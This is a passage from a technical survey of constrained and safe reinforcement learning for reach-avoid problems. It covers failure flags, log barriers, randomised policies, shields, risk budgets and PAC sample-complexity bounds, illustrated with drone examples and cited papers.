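A third option is to minimise a quantity such as energy use while keeping the reach-avoid probability above a floor $p$. This limits only the combined probability of the two failures. A floor of 0.9, for example, allows any mixture of trespasses and late arrivals with a total probability of up to 0.1. A floor can also force the drone to take risks. To succeed with probability 0.8 within three steps, it must gamble with probability at least 0.97 on the last step, so its risk of trespass is at least 0.19. A user who wants a floor on success and a tighter limit on trespass needs two constraints.

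### When the controller must remember a failure

Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, maximise the expected total reward over $N$ steps, subject to a probability of at least $p$ of reaching the target within those steps without first entering an unsafe state. They show that the best action can depend on more than the current state and the remaining time.

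Their example, retold for the drone, has three steps. A gust first carries the drone through either closed or open airspace, each with probability 0.5. Both paths lead to the same spot, with one step left. From there, the drone can land on the pad or fly into closed airspace to take a photograph for a reward of 1. Landing gives no reward, but the reach-avoid probability must be at least 0.4.

If the drone has already trespassed, the run has failed and landing can't save it, so the controller should take the photograph. If the flight has been clean, it should land with probability 0.8. The reach-avoid probability is then $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. A controller that sees only the position and the time must land with probability 0.8 in both cases, so it earns 0.2. (Ni and Kamgarpour print 0.1 for this value, but their own probabilities give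 0.2.)

When reach-avoid probability was the only objective, freezing the system in $G$ or $B$ was enough, since nothing afterwards mattered. Here rewards continue to accumulate, so the system has to keep moving. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore add a flag to the state with three values: failed, undecided and succeeded. It starts as undecided if the drone is outside both sets, changes the first time the drone enters one of them, and then stays fixed. The constraint then applies only to the last step, when the flag must be "succeeded" with probability at least $p$.

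They prove that some best policy then depends only on the state, the flag and the time. The proof assumes that the set of actions is closed and bounded, that rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the action, and that some policy has a success probability strictly above $p$.

Limiting only the probability of entering the unsafe region requires a flag with just two values. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 after the first visit to the region. Being in the region incurs a cost of 1 while the flag is still 1, and no cost afterwards. Each run therefore incurs the cost at most once, so the expected total cost equals the probability of ever entering the region.

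Some older methods avoid the flag by adding up the probabilities of being in $B$ at each step. By Boole's inequality, this sum is at least the probability of entering $B$, so keeping the sum below $c$ also keeps that probability below $c$. But a run that spends five steps in $B$ is counted five times, so the controller may be far more cautious than the cap requires.

The example also shows a weakness of the objective. After an accidental trespass, the controller deliberately commits another, and it gives up a fifth of the clean flights to get the photograph. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest counting rewards only in successful runs, but they leave open what the state must then contain. The flag is not enough in general, because a drone that has already earned a lot would lose more by failing than one that has earned nothing. Adding the reward earned so far to the state would solve this, since the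 payoff would then depend only on the final state, but it would enlarge the state space.

### Learning inside the constraint

To solve their problem without a model, Ni and Kamgarpour use a log barrier. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $P(\theta)$ its reach-avoid probability. The algorithm maximises

$$J(\theta) + \eta \log\big(P(\theta) - p\big),$$

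where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as $P(\theta)$ approaches $p$, which keeps the policy away from the limit. The gradient shows how this works:

$$\nabla J(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{P(\theta) - p}\, \nabla P(\theta).$$

The fraction acts as a penalty weight that increases automatically as the success probability falls toward the floor. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weight is 0.1 when the success probability is 10 percentage points above the floor, and 1 when it is 1 point above.

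In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy $n$ times and records the total reward and the final flag of each run. The share of successful runs estimates $P(\theta)$. To estimate $\nabla P(\theta)$, the algorithm finds the change in parameters that would make the actions of the successful runs more likely. It estimates $\nabla J(\theta)$ similarly, but weights actions by the rewards that followed. It then moves the parameters along the combined gradient. The step size depends on a cautious estimate of the distance to the floor, so steps are small when the policy is close to breaking the constraint.

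The guarantee has two parts, each of which holds with high probability. First, every policy that the algorithm tries during training stays above the floor by a margin proportional to $\eta$. (The printed theorem omits $p$ from this inequality, but the lemma used to prove it includes $p$.) Second, the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best by at most about $\varepsilon$ plus an error that depends on how well the chosen class of policies can represent the best one. The number of runs needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 64 times as many runs.

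Ni and Kamgarpour call the first part "safe exploration", but it only limits each policy's probability of failure. If $p = 0.9$ and training takes a million runs, up to about 100,000 runs may fail, and all of these may be trespasses.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that may be hard to check. Training must start from a policy that already satisfies the constraint. Ni and Kamgarpour propose checking whether such a policy exists by computing the highest reach-avoid probability with linear or dynamic programming, but this requires the model that their method is meant to do without. The policies must also explore enough, and when the success probability is near its floor, some change in the parameters must raise it at a minimum rate.

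They report no experiments and name simulations as future work. Their theoretical contribution extends their earlier method in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) from discounted problems without a deadline to problems with one.

A neural network may well start out violating the constraint, which leaves the logarithm undefined. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* replaces part of the barrier with a straight line, so the gradient still exists and moves the policy back towards the permitted region. This makes the method easier to use, but it no longer requires every policy in training to satisfy the constraint.

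### Drawing a policy by lottery

When there is no deadline, a cap on risk can make stationary policies useless. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) maximises the probability of ever reaching $G$ before $B$, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering $B$.

In their example, a drone can wait or make an attempt. An attempt leaves it in place with probability 0.9. Otherwise it ends in $B$ with probability $\beta$ and in $G$ with probability $1 - \beta$. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a cap of 0.09.

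A stationary policy makes an attempt with the same probability $q$ at every step. If $q$ is positive, the drone will eventually leave its place, and it then ends in $B$ with probability 0.1, which exceeds the cap. A smaller positive $q$ delays the attempt but leaves the total risk at 0.1. The risk is 0 only at $q = 0$, so the only stationary policy that satisfies the cap is to wait forever, and it reaches $G$ with probability 0.

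Now suppose the controller chooses randomly between two policies at the start. With probability 0.9, it makes an attempt at every step, and otherwise it always waits. The risk is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which equals the cap, and the drone reaches $G$ with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For a general $\beta$ and a cap of $\beta(1 - \beta)$, the controller can choose the first policy with probability $1 - \beta$ and succeed with probability $(1-\beta)^2$, while every stationary policy that meets the cap succeeds with probability 0. The difference between these success probabilities approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

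A policy that depends on time can produce the same probabilities without a lottery. The longer the drone has stayed in place, the more likely it is that the lottery's result would have been to wait, so the equivalent policy makes an attempt with probability 0.9 at the first step, 0.76 after 10 steps and 0.04 after 50. Attempting 21 times and then waiting forever is much simpler and nearly as good, with a risk of 0.089 and a success probability of 0.80.

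The cap holds only on average over the lottery. In nine runs out of ten, the controller follows a policy with a risk of 0.1, which is above the limit. The operator of a large fleet may accept this because they care about the total number of trespasses, but it is harder to defend to someone who relies on one particular flight after the draw.

#### Finding the lottery in a larger model

Omidi and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program. Because $G$ and $B$ are absorbing, the long-run share of time the system spends in $G$, averaged over runs, equals the probability of reaching it. The program therefore maximises the long-run frequency of $G$ while keeping the frequency of $B$ below the cap. The unknowns are the long-run frequency $z(s,a)$ of each state-action pair and a flow $y(s,a)$ that describes the movement before the system settles.

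The controller begins with a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $y(s,a)$. In each state $s$ that it visits, it switches permanently to a second policy, based on $z(s,a)$, with probability

$$\frac{z(s)}{z(s) + y(s)},$$

where $z(s)$ and $y(s)$ are sums over the actions. In the example, $z = 0.1$ and $y = 9$ for the starting state, so the drone makes an attempt at every step until a random switch, with probability 0.011 per step, makes it wait forever. This gives the same 0.81 and 0.09 as the draw at the start.

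Omidi and colleagues test the method on a ship that crosses a river towards a port in random wind. The ship must avoid the banks and an island, and it can anchor safely in shallow water on the way.

| Required probability of staying safe | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Hits island or leaves river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

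With the strictest requirement, the ship almost always gives up on reaching the port. The loosest requirement has no effect, and the ship never anchors permanently.

Over 12 safety requirements, the switching policy increases the probability of reaching the port by 0 to 16% relative to a stationary policy from the same linear program. The largest relative gain is from 0.138 to 0.160. These gains are much smaller than in the three-state example, and the true benefit of switching may be smaller still, because the stationary policy used for comparison is not necessarily the best stationary policy that satisfies the cap. The guarantees apply only to a grid model, whose transition probabilities come from 100 simulated disturbances for each state and action.

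#### What changes with a deadline

A deadline removes the extreme gap. In the three-state example with $N$ steps, a stationary policy has a risk of $0.1\,(1 - (1 - 0.1q)^N)$, which changes continuously with $q$. With 40 steps, attempting with probability $q = 0.56$ at every step meets the cap exactly and also succeeds with probability 0.81. With 21 steps or fewer, the drone can attempt at every step without exceeding the cap.

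Stationary policies can still do worse, but for the usual reason that the best action depends on the time left. For the hovering drone with three steps and a cap of 0.1, the best stationary policy succeeds with probability 0.671, compared with 0.732 for the best time-dependent one.

The need to randomise does carry over. With a deadline, for any lottery among policies there is a time-dependent policy that reaches each state at each time with the same probability. The hovering drone can decide at the start, with probability 0.51, to gamble if it reaches the last step, or it can make that random choice at the last step. Its success probability and risk are the same either way.

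### The cheapest policy that is reliable enough

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, by Jingduo Pan and colleagues, uses the floor on success probability differently. Wherever some policy can succeed with probability at least $p$, the controller should minimise its expected discounted cost while keeping its success probability at or above $p$. Everywhere else, it should maximise the success probability. The problem has no deadline, and the number of steps in the training algorithm only sets the length of training runs.

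The controller needs to know where it meets the floor. Pan and colleagues define a certificate as a function that is never higher than the true success probability of the current policy. One such function is the expected discounted reward for arrival, which multiplies a success at step $T_G$ by $\gamma^{T_G}$. It gives the learner no information until a run reaches the target, so they propose a second equation that does. Scaled so that its values lie between −1 and 1 on the two sets, it is

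$$U(s) = \max\Big\{ h(s),\; \min\big\{ g(s),\; \gamma\, E[U(s')] \big\} \Big\}.$$

Here $h$ is 1 in the avoid set and −1 elsewhere, and $g$ is −1 in the target and positive elsewhere. The designer can let $g$ decrease towards the target so that the learner receives a signal before reaching it. If the solution $U(s)$ is negative, the policy succeeds from $s$ with probability at least $-U(s)$.

This bound is low for long runs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a drone that is certain to arrive after 100 steps gets a bound of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by the average of $\gamma^{T_G}$ over successful runs, which a separate network estimates. For the drone, this gives the correct value of 1. They point out that the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

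The division corrects only for the discount. For the gamble, which ends on the pad with probability 0.6 and in closed airspace with probability 0.4, the equation subtracts the probability of a trespass from that of success, like a penalty with $\lambda = 1$. It gives $U = \gamma(-0.6 + 0.4) = -0.2\gamma$, so the corrected estimate is 0.2, although the true success probability is 0.6. With the simpler certificate, dividing would give exactly 0.6. In a test on a frozen lake, the correction made the estimates much more accurate, but the test used the simpler certificate, so it does not show that the second one is accurate.

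The algorithm treats a state as meeting the floor if the corrected estimate is at least $p$. In such states, it tries to both lower the cost and raise the success probability. If the two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. In other states, it only tries to raise the success probability. Pan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for this substitute objective, under standard conditions on learning rates and exploration. They do not require the policies to satisfy the floor during training.

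#### Benchmarks

The experiments use three deterministic tasks (steering a point to a goal, flying a fixed-wing aircraft and swinging up a pendulum) and two simulated robots, a hopper and a running "half-cheetah", whose actions have 10% random noise. The floor is 0.5. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the target with each certificate, both with the correction and after the same amount of training.

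| Task | Discounted arrival | Second equation |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 43.9 | 79.9 |
| Hopper | 32.2 | 94.3 |
| Point to goal | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1 | 87.6 |

The second equation helps a lot even though its estimate can be less accurate, which suggests that the extra training signal matters more here than accuracy. On the two noisy robots, the method also had lower costs and higher success rates than all the methods Pan and colleagues compared it with.

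One of these was RC-PPO, a method for deterministic systems from *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by So, Ge and Fan. With equal training, RC-PPO reached the target in 62.3% of runs on the point task, compared with 78.5% for the newer method, and in 74.0% of runs on the aircraft task, compared with 88.7%.

In these experiments, $p$ worked more like a tuning parameter than a limit that the policy only just met. On the hopper, any value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at moderate cost. Values from 0.8 to 1 raised the cost sharply but hardly improved the success rate. With $p = 0$, the robot barely moved, because staying still had the lowest cost.

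Without a deadline, the method saved cost on the pendulum by taking longer, smoother paths, which might be too slow for a user with a fixed time limit. Adding the remaining time to the state and removing the discount would give the constraint a deadline. The correction would then be unnecessary because $\gamma^{T_G}$ would always be 1.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield checks each action the learning algorithm chooses before it reaches the system, and blocks the action if it is too risky. The algorithm can then explore the remaining actions freely, starting with the first training run.

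The shield computes the risk with a backward recursion. Let $\rho_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of entering $B$ within the next $k$ steps that any policy can achieve from $s$. It is 1 in $B$ and 0 in $G$ (if arrival ends the run), and $\rho_0(s) = 0$ for every state outside $B$. For all other states,

$$\rho_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho_{k-1}(s'), \qquad \rho_k(s) = \min_a \rho_k(s,a).$$

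The shield blocks action $a$ if $\rho_k(s,a)$ exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the safest one.

A shield requires a model of every movement that could lead to $B$, but not of the rewards or the target. If the model gives an action a risk of 0.08 but the true risk is 0.12, a shield with a limit of 0.1 will allow it. Using upper bounds on the risk, such as those from an interval MDP, prevents this error but blocks more actions. The look-ahead must also be long enough. If a fast drone needs five steps to stop, a shield with a three-step look-ahead may detect no risk until the drone can no longer avoid closed airspace.

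Even with an exact model, a limit on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. The recursion calculates the risk of an action as if the controller will be as safe as possible afterwards, but the controller may take another risk at the next step. If each action has a 0.05 probability of causing a trespass, a shield with a limit of 0.1 allows all of them, and the risk over 40 steps is $1 - 0.95^{40} = 0.87$.

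A shield can also make the target unreachable. Suppose the only way to the pad is through a gap where the wind blows the drone into closed airspace with probability 0.15. With a limit of 0.1, the shield never lets the drone enter the gap, so the drone waits outside until time runs out, with zero risk and zero probability of success. A cap of 0.1 on the risk of the whole run would let the drone take the gap in two thirds of the runs and succeed with probability 0.57. Training cannot recover this loss, because the learner never tries the blocked action.

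*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, with no discount and no deadline, to stay below a given level.

A controller can enforce such a limit action by action by tracking a risk budget as part of the state. The budget starts at the cap $c$. When the controller acts, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. States in $B$ must get a budget of 1, and every other state must get at least the lowest risk achievable from there in the time left. By induction, the probability of entering $B$ is then at most $c$, whichever permitted actions the learner chooses.

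For the hovering drone with three steps and a risk cap of 0.1, a first cautious attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. A drone that has landed on the pad needs no risk budget, so the controller can assign $0.1/0.7 = 0.143$ to the case where the drone is still hovering. After a second failed attempt, the budget rises to $0.143/0.7 = 0.204$. The gamble has a risk of 0.4, so the drone may take it with probability $0.204/0.4 = 0.51$, as in the best policy under the cap. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.1 per action would block the gamble and leave the success probability at 0.657.

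## How much data a guarantee needs

A shield or a risk budget needs correct transition probabilities, but a controller that learns from experience has only estimates of them. The deadline determines whether finite data can make these estimates good enough.

Suppose the drone waits beside the pad for a lull. At each step, a lull comes with an unknown probability $q$ and lets the drone land; otherwise nothing changes. With no deadline, the drone succeeds with probability 0 if $q = 0$ and with probability 1 if $q$ is positive, however small. A million steps without a lull are compatible with both $q = 0$ and $q = 10^{-9}$, so these data leave the success probability completely open. With a deadline of $N$ steps, the success probability is

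$$1 - (1-q)^N \le Nq,$$

which is about 0.095 for $q = 0.001$ and $N = 100$. For $q = 10^{-9}$ it is at most $10^{-7}$, so a learner that mistakes this $q$ for 0 makes no error that matters.

### Which objectives can be learned

A PAC guarantee for an objective must cover every permitted error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

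In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) determine which objectives written in linear temporal logic (LTL) allow such a guarantee. LTL is a language for statements about infinite runs, such as "the drone eventually reaches the pad". A formula is finitary if there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies it. They prove that an algorithm with a PAC guarantee and a polynomial number of samples exists if and only if the formula is finitary. Reaching $G$ before $B$ within $N$ steps is finitary, but "eventually reach $G$" and "never enter $B$" are not.

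The impossibility proof uses two models that look the same until a rare event happens. In the first model, action 1 takes the drone to the pad with probability $p$, action 2 takes it into closed airspace with probability $p$, and otherwise the drone stays in place. The second model swaps the two actions. Each model's best policy succeeds with probability 1, but any single policy's success probabilities in the two models add up to at most 1. So no policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both models when $\varepsilon < 1/2$.

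Until the learner has seen the drone leave its place, its data are the same in both models, and in at least one of them it picks a bad policy at least half the time. After $m$ samples, it has still seen nothing with probability at least $(1-p)^m$. It therefore needs $\tfrac12 (1-p)^m \le \delta$, or

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 samples if $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for all models.

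A deadline removes the difficulty, because a transition too rare to show up in the data is also too rare to affect the probability of success by more than $\varepsilon$. Within $N$ steps, the best policy succeeds with probability at most $Np$, so with $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best if $p$ is below 0.0005. If $p$ is larger, 6,000 samples are enough to identify, with probability at least 95%, which action leads to the pad.

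Yang and colleagues extend the impossibility to every formula that is not finitary. For any such formula, some run can repeat one stretch any number of times while its outcome still depends on whether the repetition ever stops. They build this stretch into a larger version of the two models, where satisfying the formula amounts to reaching the pad. For finitary formulas, they convert the objective into a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps and apply an existing algorithm. Under their definition, the constants in the polynomial can depend on the formula, so the theorem does not show how fast the number of samples grows with $N$.

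At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for safety without a deadline in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They add that a modified proof covers reachability. In their definition, the learner proposes a new policy after every sample, and at most $M$ of these policies may be more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. $M$ can be any function of the problem's size, $\varepsilon$ and the permitted failure probability, so it need not be polynomial.

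Their proof also uses a pair of models in which no policy is near-optimal for both. Each model differs from a common third model only by a rare transition. If this transition is rare enough, the first $2M+1$ samples from each member of the pair look exactly like samples from the third model with probability at least 0.9. Therefore, when the learner runs on the third model, for each member of the pair there must be a probability of at least 0.8 that most of the first $2M+1$ proposals are near-optimal for that member. These two events cannot both happen, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1, which contradicts the sum of at least 1.6.

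### Knowledge in place of a deadline

These theorems require one algorithm to work for all models. A user who knows something about the model can still get a guarantee without a deadline.

The most common assumption is a known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the learner can rule out, with 99% confidence, a transition that has not appeared in 459 samples. But data cannot confirm this bound. If some transition has probability 0.0001, the learner will probably conclude that it does not exist.

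Even with a correct $p_{\min}$, the learner may need an enormous number of steps. Suppose the drone must make ten successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back to the start. Here $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and the drone eventually arrives with probability 1, but it takes about 11 billion steps on average.

Fu and Topcu (2014) assume instead that the learner knows which transitions are possible. That knowledge is enough to solve the example with the two actions immediately, but it is not enough in general. If an action rarely leaves the current state, and leads to $G$ or $B$ with unknown probabilities when it does, the learner still has to wait for many of these rare exits to estimate the probabilities. This may explain why Fu and Topcu's bound also depends, as Yang and colleagues report, on how long the system takes to reach a steady state.

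*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) assumes a bound on the average time a successful run takes. For a single controller, suppose that at least one of the policies with the highest probability of ever reaching the target takes at most $L$ steps on average when it succeeds. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of that policy's successful runs take longer than $2L/\varepsilon$ steps, so a deadline of that length lowers the best success probability by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The learner can then solve the problem with a deadline to within $\varepsilon/2$, for a total error of at most $\varepsilon$. The printed proof uses $L+1$ instead of $L$, because the best average time may be a limit that no policy attains. With $L = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, its deadline is $2(L+1)/\varepsilon = 2{,}040$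 steps.

This assumption does not contradict the impossibility theorem. In the two-action example, $L$ is $1/p$, so a bound on $L$ is also a bound on how rare the transition can be. Asadi and colleagues leave estimating $L$ for particular models to future work. They also compare $L$ with $p_{\min}$, which bounds the average time only by $(1/p_{\min})^{|S|}$, usually far above the true value.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves that, for reachability problems with fixed numbers of states and actions, the samples needed per state and action can grow in proportion to $B/\varepsilon^2$, where $B$ is a model parameter that can be arbitrarily large.

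Other methods accept a weaker guarantee. An algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) returns a policy together with the error bound it has achieved so far, but this bound may be 1, which is uninformative. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for optimality in the limit. A learner can work towards this by repeatedly lowering its guess for $p_{\min}$ until it is low enough, although the user never knows when that has happened.

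Replacing the objective with a discounted reward makes learning possible but may change which policy is optimal. Alur and colleagues give a small set of states and actions for which every discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole past, leads to the wrong policy for some transition probabilities. In their proof, the route certain to reach the target is so slow that discounting removes most of its value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls such objectives proxies because they match the original objective only in a limit that no parameter setting reaches.

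### From errors in the model to errors in the probability

With a deadline, the effect of model error is easy to bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. Suppose the learned distribution over next states is within total variation distance $e$ of the true one for every state and action.

Fix a policy, and let $d_n$ be the largest difference, over all states, between its success probabilities in the learned and the true model with $n$ steps left. The two models can disagree about a state for two reasons. They assign different values to the next states, which contributes at most $d_{n-1}$. They also weight these values differently, which contributes at most $e$, because the values lie between 0 and 1. So $d_n \le d_{n-1} + e$, and since $d_0 = 0$,

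$$d_N \le Ne.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $N = 100$, the learned model's estimate of any policy's success probability is off by at most $Ne = 0.1$. The policy that is best in the learned model has a true success probability within $2Ne = 0.2$ of the highest achievable, because the model may overestimate this policy's probability by 0.1 and underestimate the true best policy's by 0.1.

The bound is almost exact for the drone that waits for a lull. If the learned model has $q = 0$ and the truth is $q = 0.001$, then $e = 0.001$ and the true error is 0.095. It is very loose if runs end early. Suppose the drone makes cautious attempts that succeed with probability 0.3, but the learned model has 0.301. After 100 steps, the success probability is within $10^{-15}$ of 1 in both models. Errors in the transitions matter only while the outcome is open, so for a fixed policy $\pi$ the number of steps $N$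 can give way to the expected length of a run:

$$\big|\hat P^\pi - P^\pi\big| \;\le\; e \; E^\pi\big[\min(T_G, T_B, N)\big].$$

Cautious attempts last 3.3 steps on average, so this bound gives an error of at most 0.0033. The actual error can be even smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel, and an error that shifts probability between next states of similar value has little effect. If $Ne$ is 1 or more, the original bound gives no information.

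Without a deadline, no bound of this kind exists. Suppose the drone can either wait for a lull that never comes or take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.6. If the learned model gives the lull a probability of $10^{-6}$ at each step, waiting succeeds with probability 1 in that model, so the drone waits forever and never lands. With a deadline of 100 steps, waiting succeeds with probability of only about 0.0001 in the same model, and the drone correctly gambles. Alur and colleagues give an example for safety in which an arbitrarily small model error leads to a policy that is safe with probability 0, even though another policy is safe with probability 1.

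Even a fixed policy is hard to assess without a deadline. Samples cannot prove that the policy reaches its target with probability 1 from every state unless the learner has extra information such as $p_{\min}$, because the samples may miss rare transitions (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026, *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*).

With that information, the method first learns a model and computes the expected number of steps to the target from each state. In the learned model, this number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If it also falls by at least some fixed positive amount per step on average in the true system, the policy is certain to reach the target. Let $\eta$ be the sum of all absolute errors in the transition probabilities, and $h_{\max}$ the largest expected number of steps. The average fall in the true system is then at least $1 - \eta h_{\max}$, so the expected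 time to arrival affects this bound much as $N$ affects the bound $Ne$.

The guarantee may need an unrealistic amount of data. If the shortest path to the target has up to $D$ steps, Akshay and colleagues require an accuracy of $(p_{\min}/2)^D / (2D)$. For $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $D = 10$, this is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. In practice, the condition is often stricter than necessary. They slightly changed the transition probabilities in seven small models, and the proof remained valid in all seven, including three where $1 - \eta h_{\max}$, the lower bound on the fall per step, was negative. In a model with 100 states, this bound was $-105.7$, while the actual fall was at least 0.96. They leave extending the result to reach-avoid problems for future work.

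### How the number of runs grows with the deadline

Given the bound $Ne$, a simple method is to sample every action in every state until $e$ is small, then run the backward recursion on the learned model. With 9 possible next states, about 2 million samples of an action reduce the expected total variation error to 0.001. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so doubling the deadline requires four times as many samples per state and action for the same guarantee.

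Better algorithms avoid this growth. In a reach-avoid problem, the total reward of a run is at most 1. For problems with this limit, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) conjectured that the number of runs must still grow in proportion to $N$. Wang and colleagues (2020) refuted this with an algorithm whose number of runs grows only logarithmically with $N$, although its computing time is exponential. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found a polynomial-time algorithm that needs about

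$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can do better than $SA/\varepsilon^2$ in general, since even problems with a single step require that many runs.

Many earlier bounds assume that the reward at each step is at most $1/N$. A reach-avoid problem violates this assumption because the whole reward comes at once. The bound by Zanette and Brunskill (2019) does apply, but it contains a term that grows as $N^{3/2}$. The table gives the three bounds for the frozen lake with 35 cells, four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only for comparing the bounds.

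| Bound | Runs for $N = 24$ | Runs for $N = 2{,}400$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zanette and Brunskill | 2.1 million | 1.9 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | $10^{14}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | 154,000 | 154,000 |

A rough calculation shows why $N$ disappears from the leading term. Suppose the learner follows the best policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ on average $w(s,a)$ times per run. After $K$ runs, it has about $K w(s,a)$ samples of this action. Let $v(s,a)$ be the variance of the value of the next state. The typical error in the estimated mean of this value is then $\sqrt{v/(Kw)}$, and each use of the action adds this error to the estimated success probability. The total is at most

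$$\sum_{s,a} w \sqrt{\frac{v}{K w}} \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \sqrt{\frac{w v}{K}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{SA}{K} \sum_{s,a} w v}.$$

The last sum is the variance of a run's outcome, which is either 0 or 1, so it is at most $1/4$ however many steps the run has. The error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after $K = SA/(4\varepsilon^2)$ runs. A real algorithm must also explore other actions and work with estimated values, which makes the proof much harder. Zhang and colleagues also describe the sum of the variances over a run as a crucial quantity to control.

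The calculation assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner can pool samples of an action from all steps. If the probabilities change between steps, the learner must estimate $SAN$ separate distributions instead of $SA$, and the leading term becomes $SAN/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang and colleagues note that the extra factor of $N$ is unavoidable.

As with Q-learning, an algorithm loses this advantage if it treats each pair of state and remaining time as an unrelated state. With a deadline of 24, the lake's 35 cells then become 840 states, and the bound rises from 154,000 to 58 million runs.

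The bound is on the number of runs, and each run can last up to $N$ steps, so the number of observed transitions may still grow in proportion to $N$. The term $S^2A/\varepsilon$ is also large for big models. For the earlier drone grid, with 50,000 states, 5 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is 250 billion, compared with 100 million for $SA/\varepsilon^2$. The $S^2A/\varepsilon$ term dominates unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/S$.

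Combining this algorithm with the reduction by Asadi and colleagues bounds the number of training runs a single controller needs when there is no deadline. If successful runs take at most $L$ steps on average, this number grows only logarithmically with $L$, though each run can last about $2L/\varepsilon$ steps. Asadi and colleagues' own bound, for a deadline of $L$ steps, grows as $S^3 L^7 A / \varepsilon^3$, but it covers the harder case of two opposing players who learn without sharing their observations or a common algorithm.

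### Continuous states and neural networks

All these bounds depend on the number of states, so they don't apply to a system with infinitely many. Dividing the state space into cells makes the number finite but usually far too large. The earlier example of a drone in a square has 500 million cells, so with 5 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the term $S^2A/\varepsilon$ is more than $10^{19}$ runs.

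An algorithm can learn about unvisited states only by assuming that nearby states behave similarly. As with gridding, it can bound its error only if it knows how fast the system's behaviour can change between states. Grover and colleagues note that reinforcement learning methods without a continuity assumption have no guarantee.

The model-error bound remains valid for continuous states, but its condition can be impossible to meet. If gusts have a standard deviation of 1 metre, a model that misplaces the drone's average next position by 1 millimetre has a total variation error of about 0.0004, which gives $Ne = 0.04$ for 100 steps. If the drone moves without noise, the same 1-millimetre mistake gives a total variation error of 1, because the true and learned models never predict the same position. The bound is then useless, even though the learned model may be excellent in practice.

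Neural networks add a further problem, because their test error is an average over the states in the test data, whereas $e$ must hold for every state and action that the policy may use. A model that is perfect in 99.9% of states and completely wrong in the rest has an average error of only 0.001. But if one of the wrong states looks like a shortcut to the pad in the model, the policy that is best in the model will send every run through it. The model may then predict a success probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.

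The proof for finite models handles this problem by counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state and adding a bonus for the remaining uncertainty. In a continuous space, the learner may never visit the same state twice, which makes the counts useless. Training a network may also fail to find the best fit to the data. The PAC lemma of Liu and colleagues does not help here because it assumes a learning algorithm that already has a guarantee. For a controller trained with a neural network, it is therefore usually more practical to seek a guarantee for the finished policy than for the learning process.

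## Checking a trained controller

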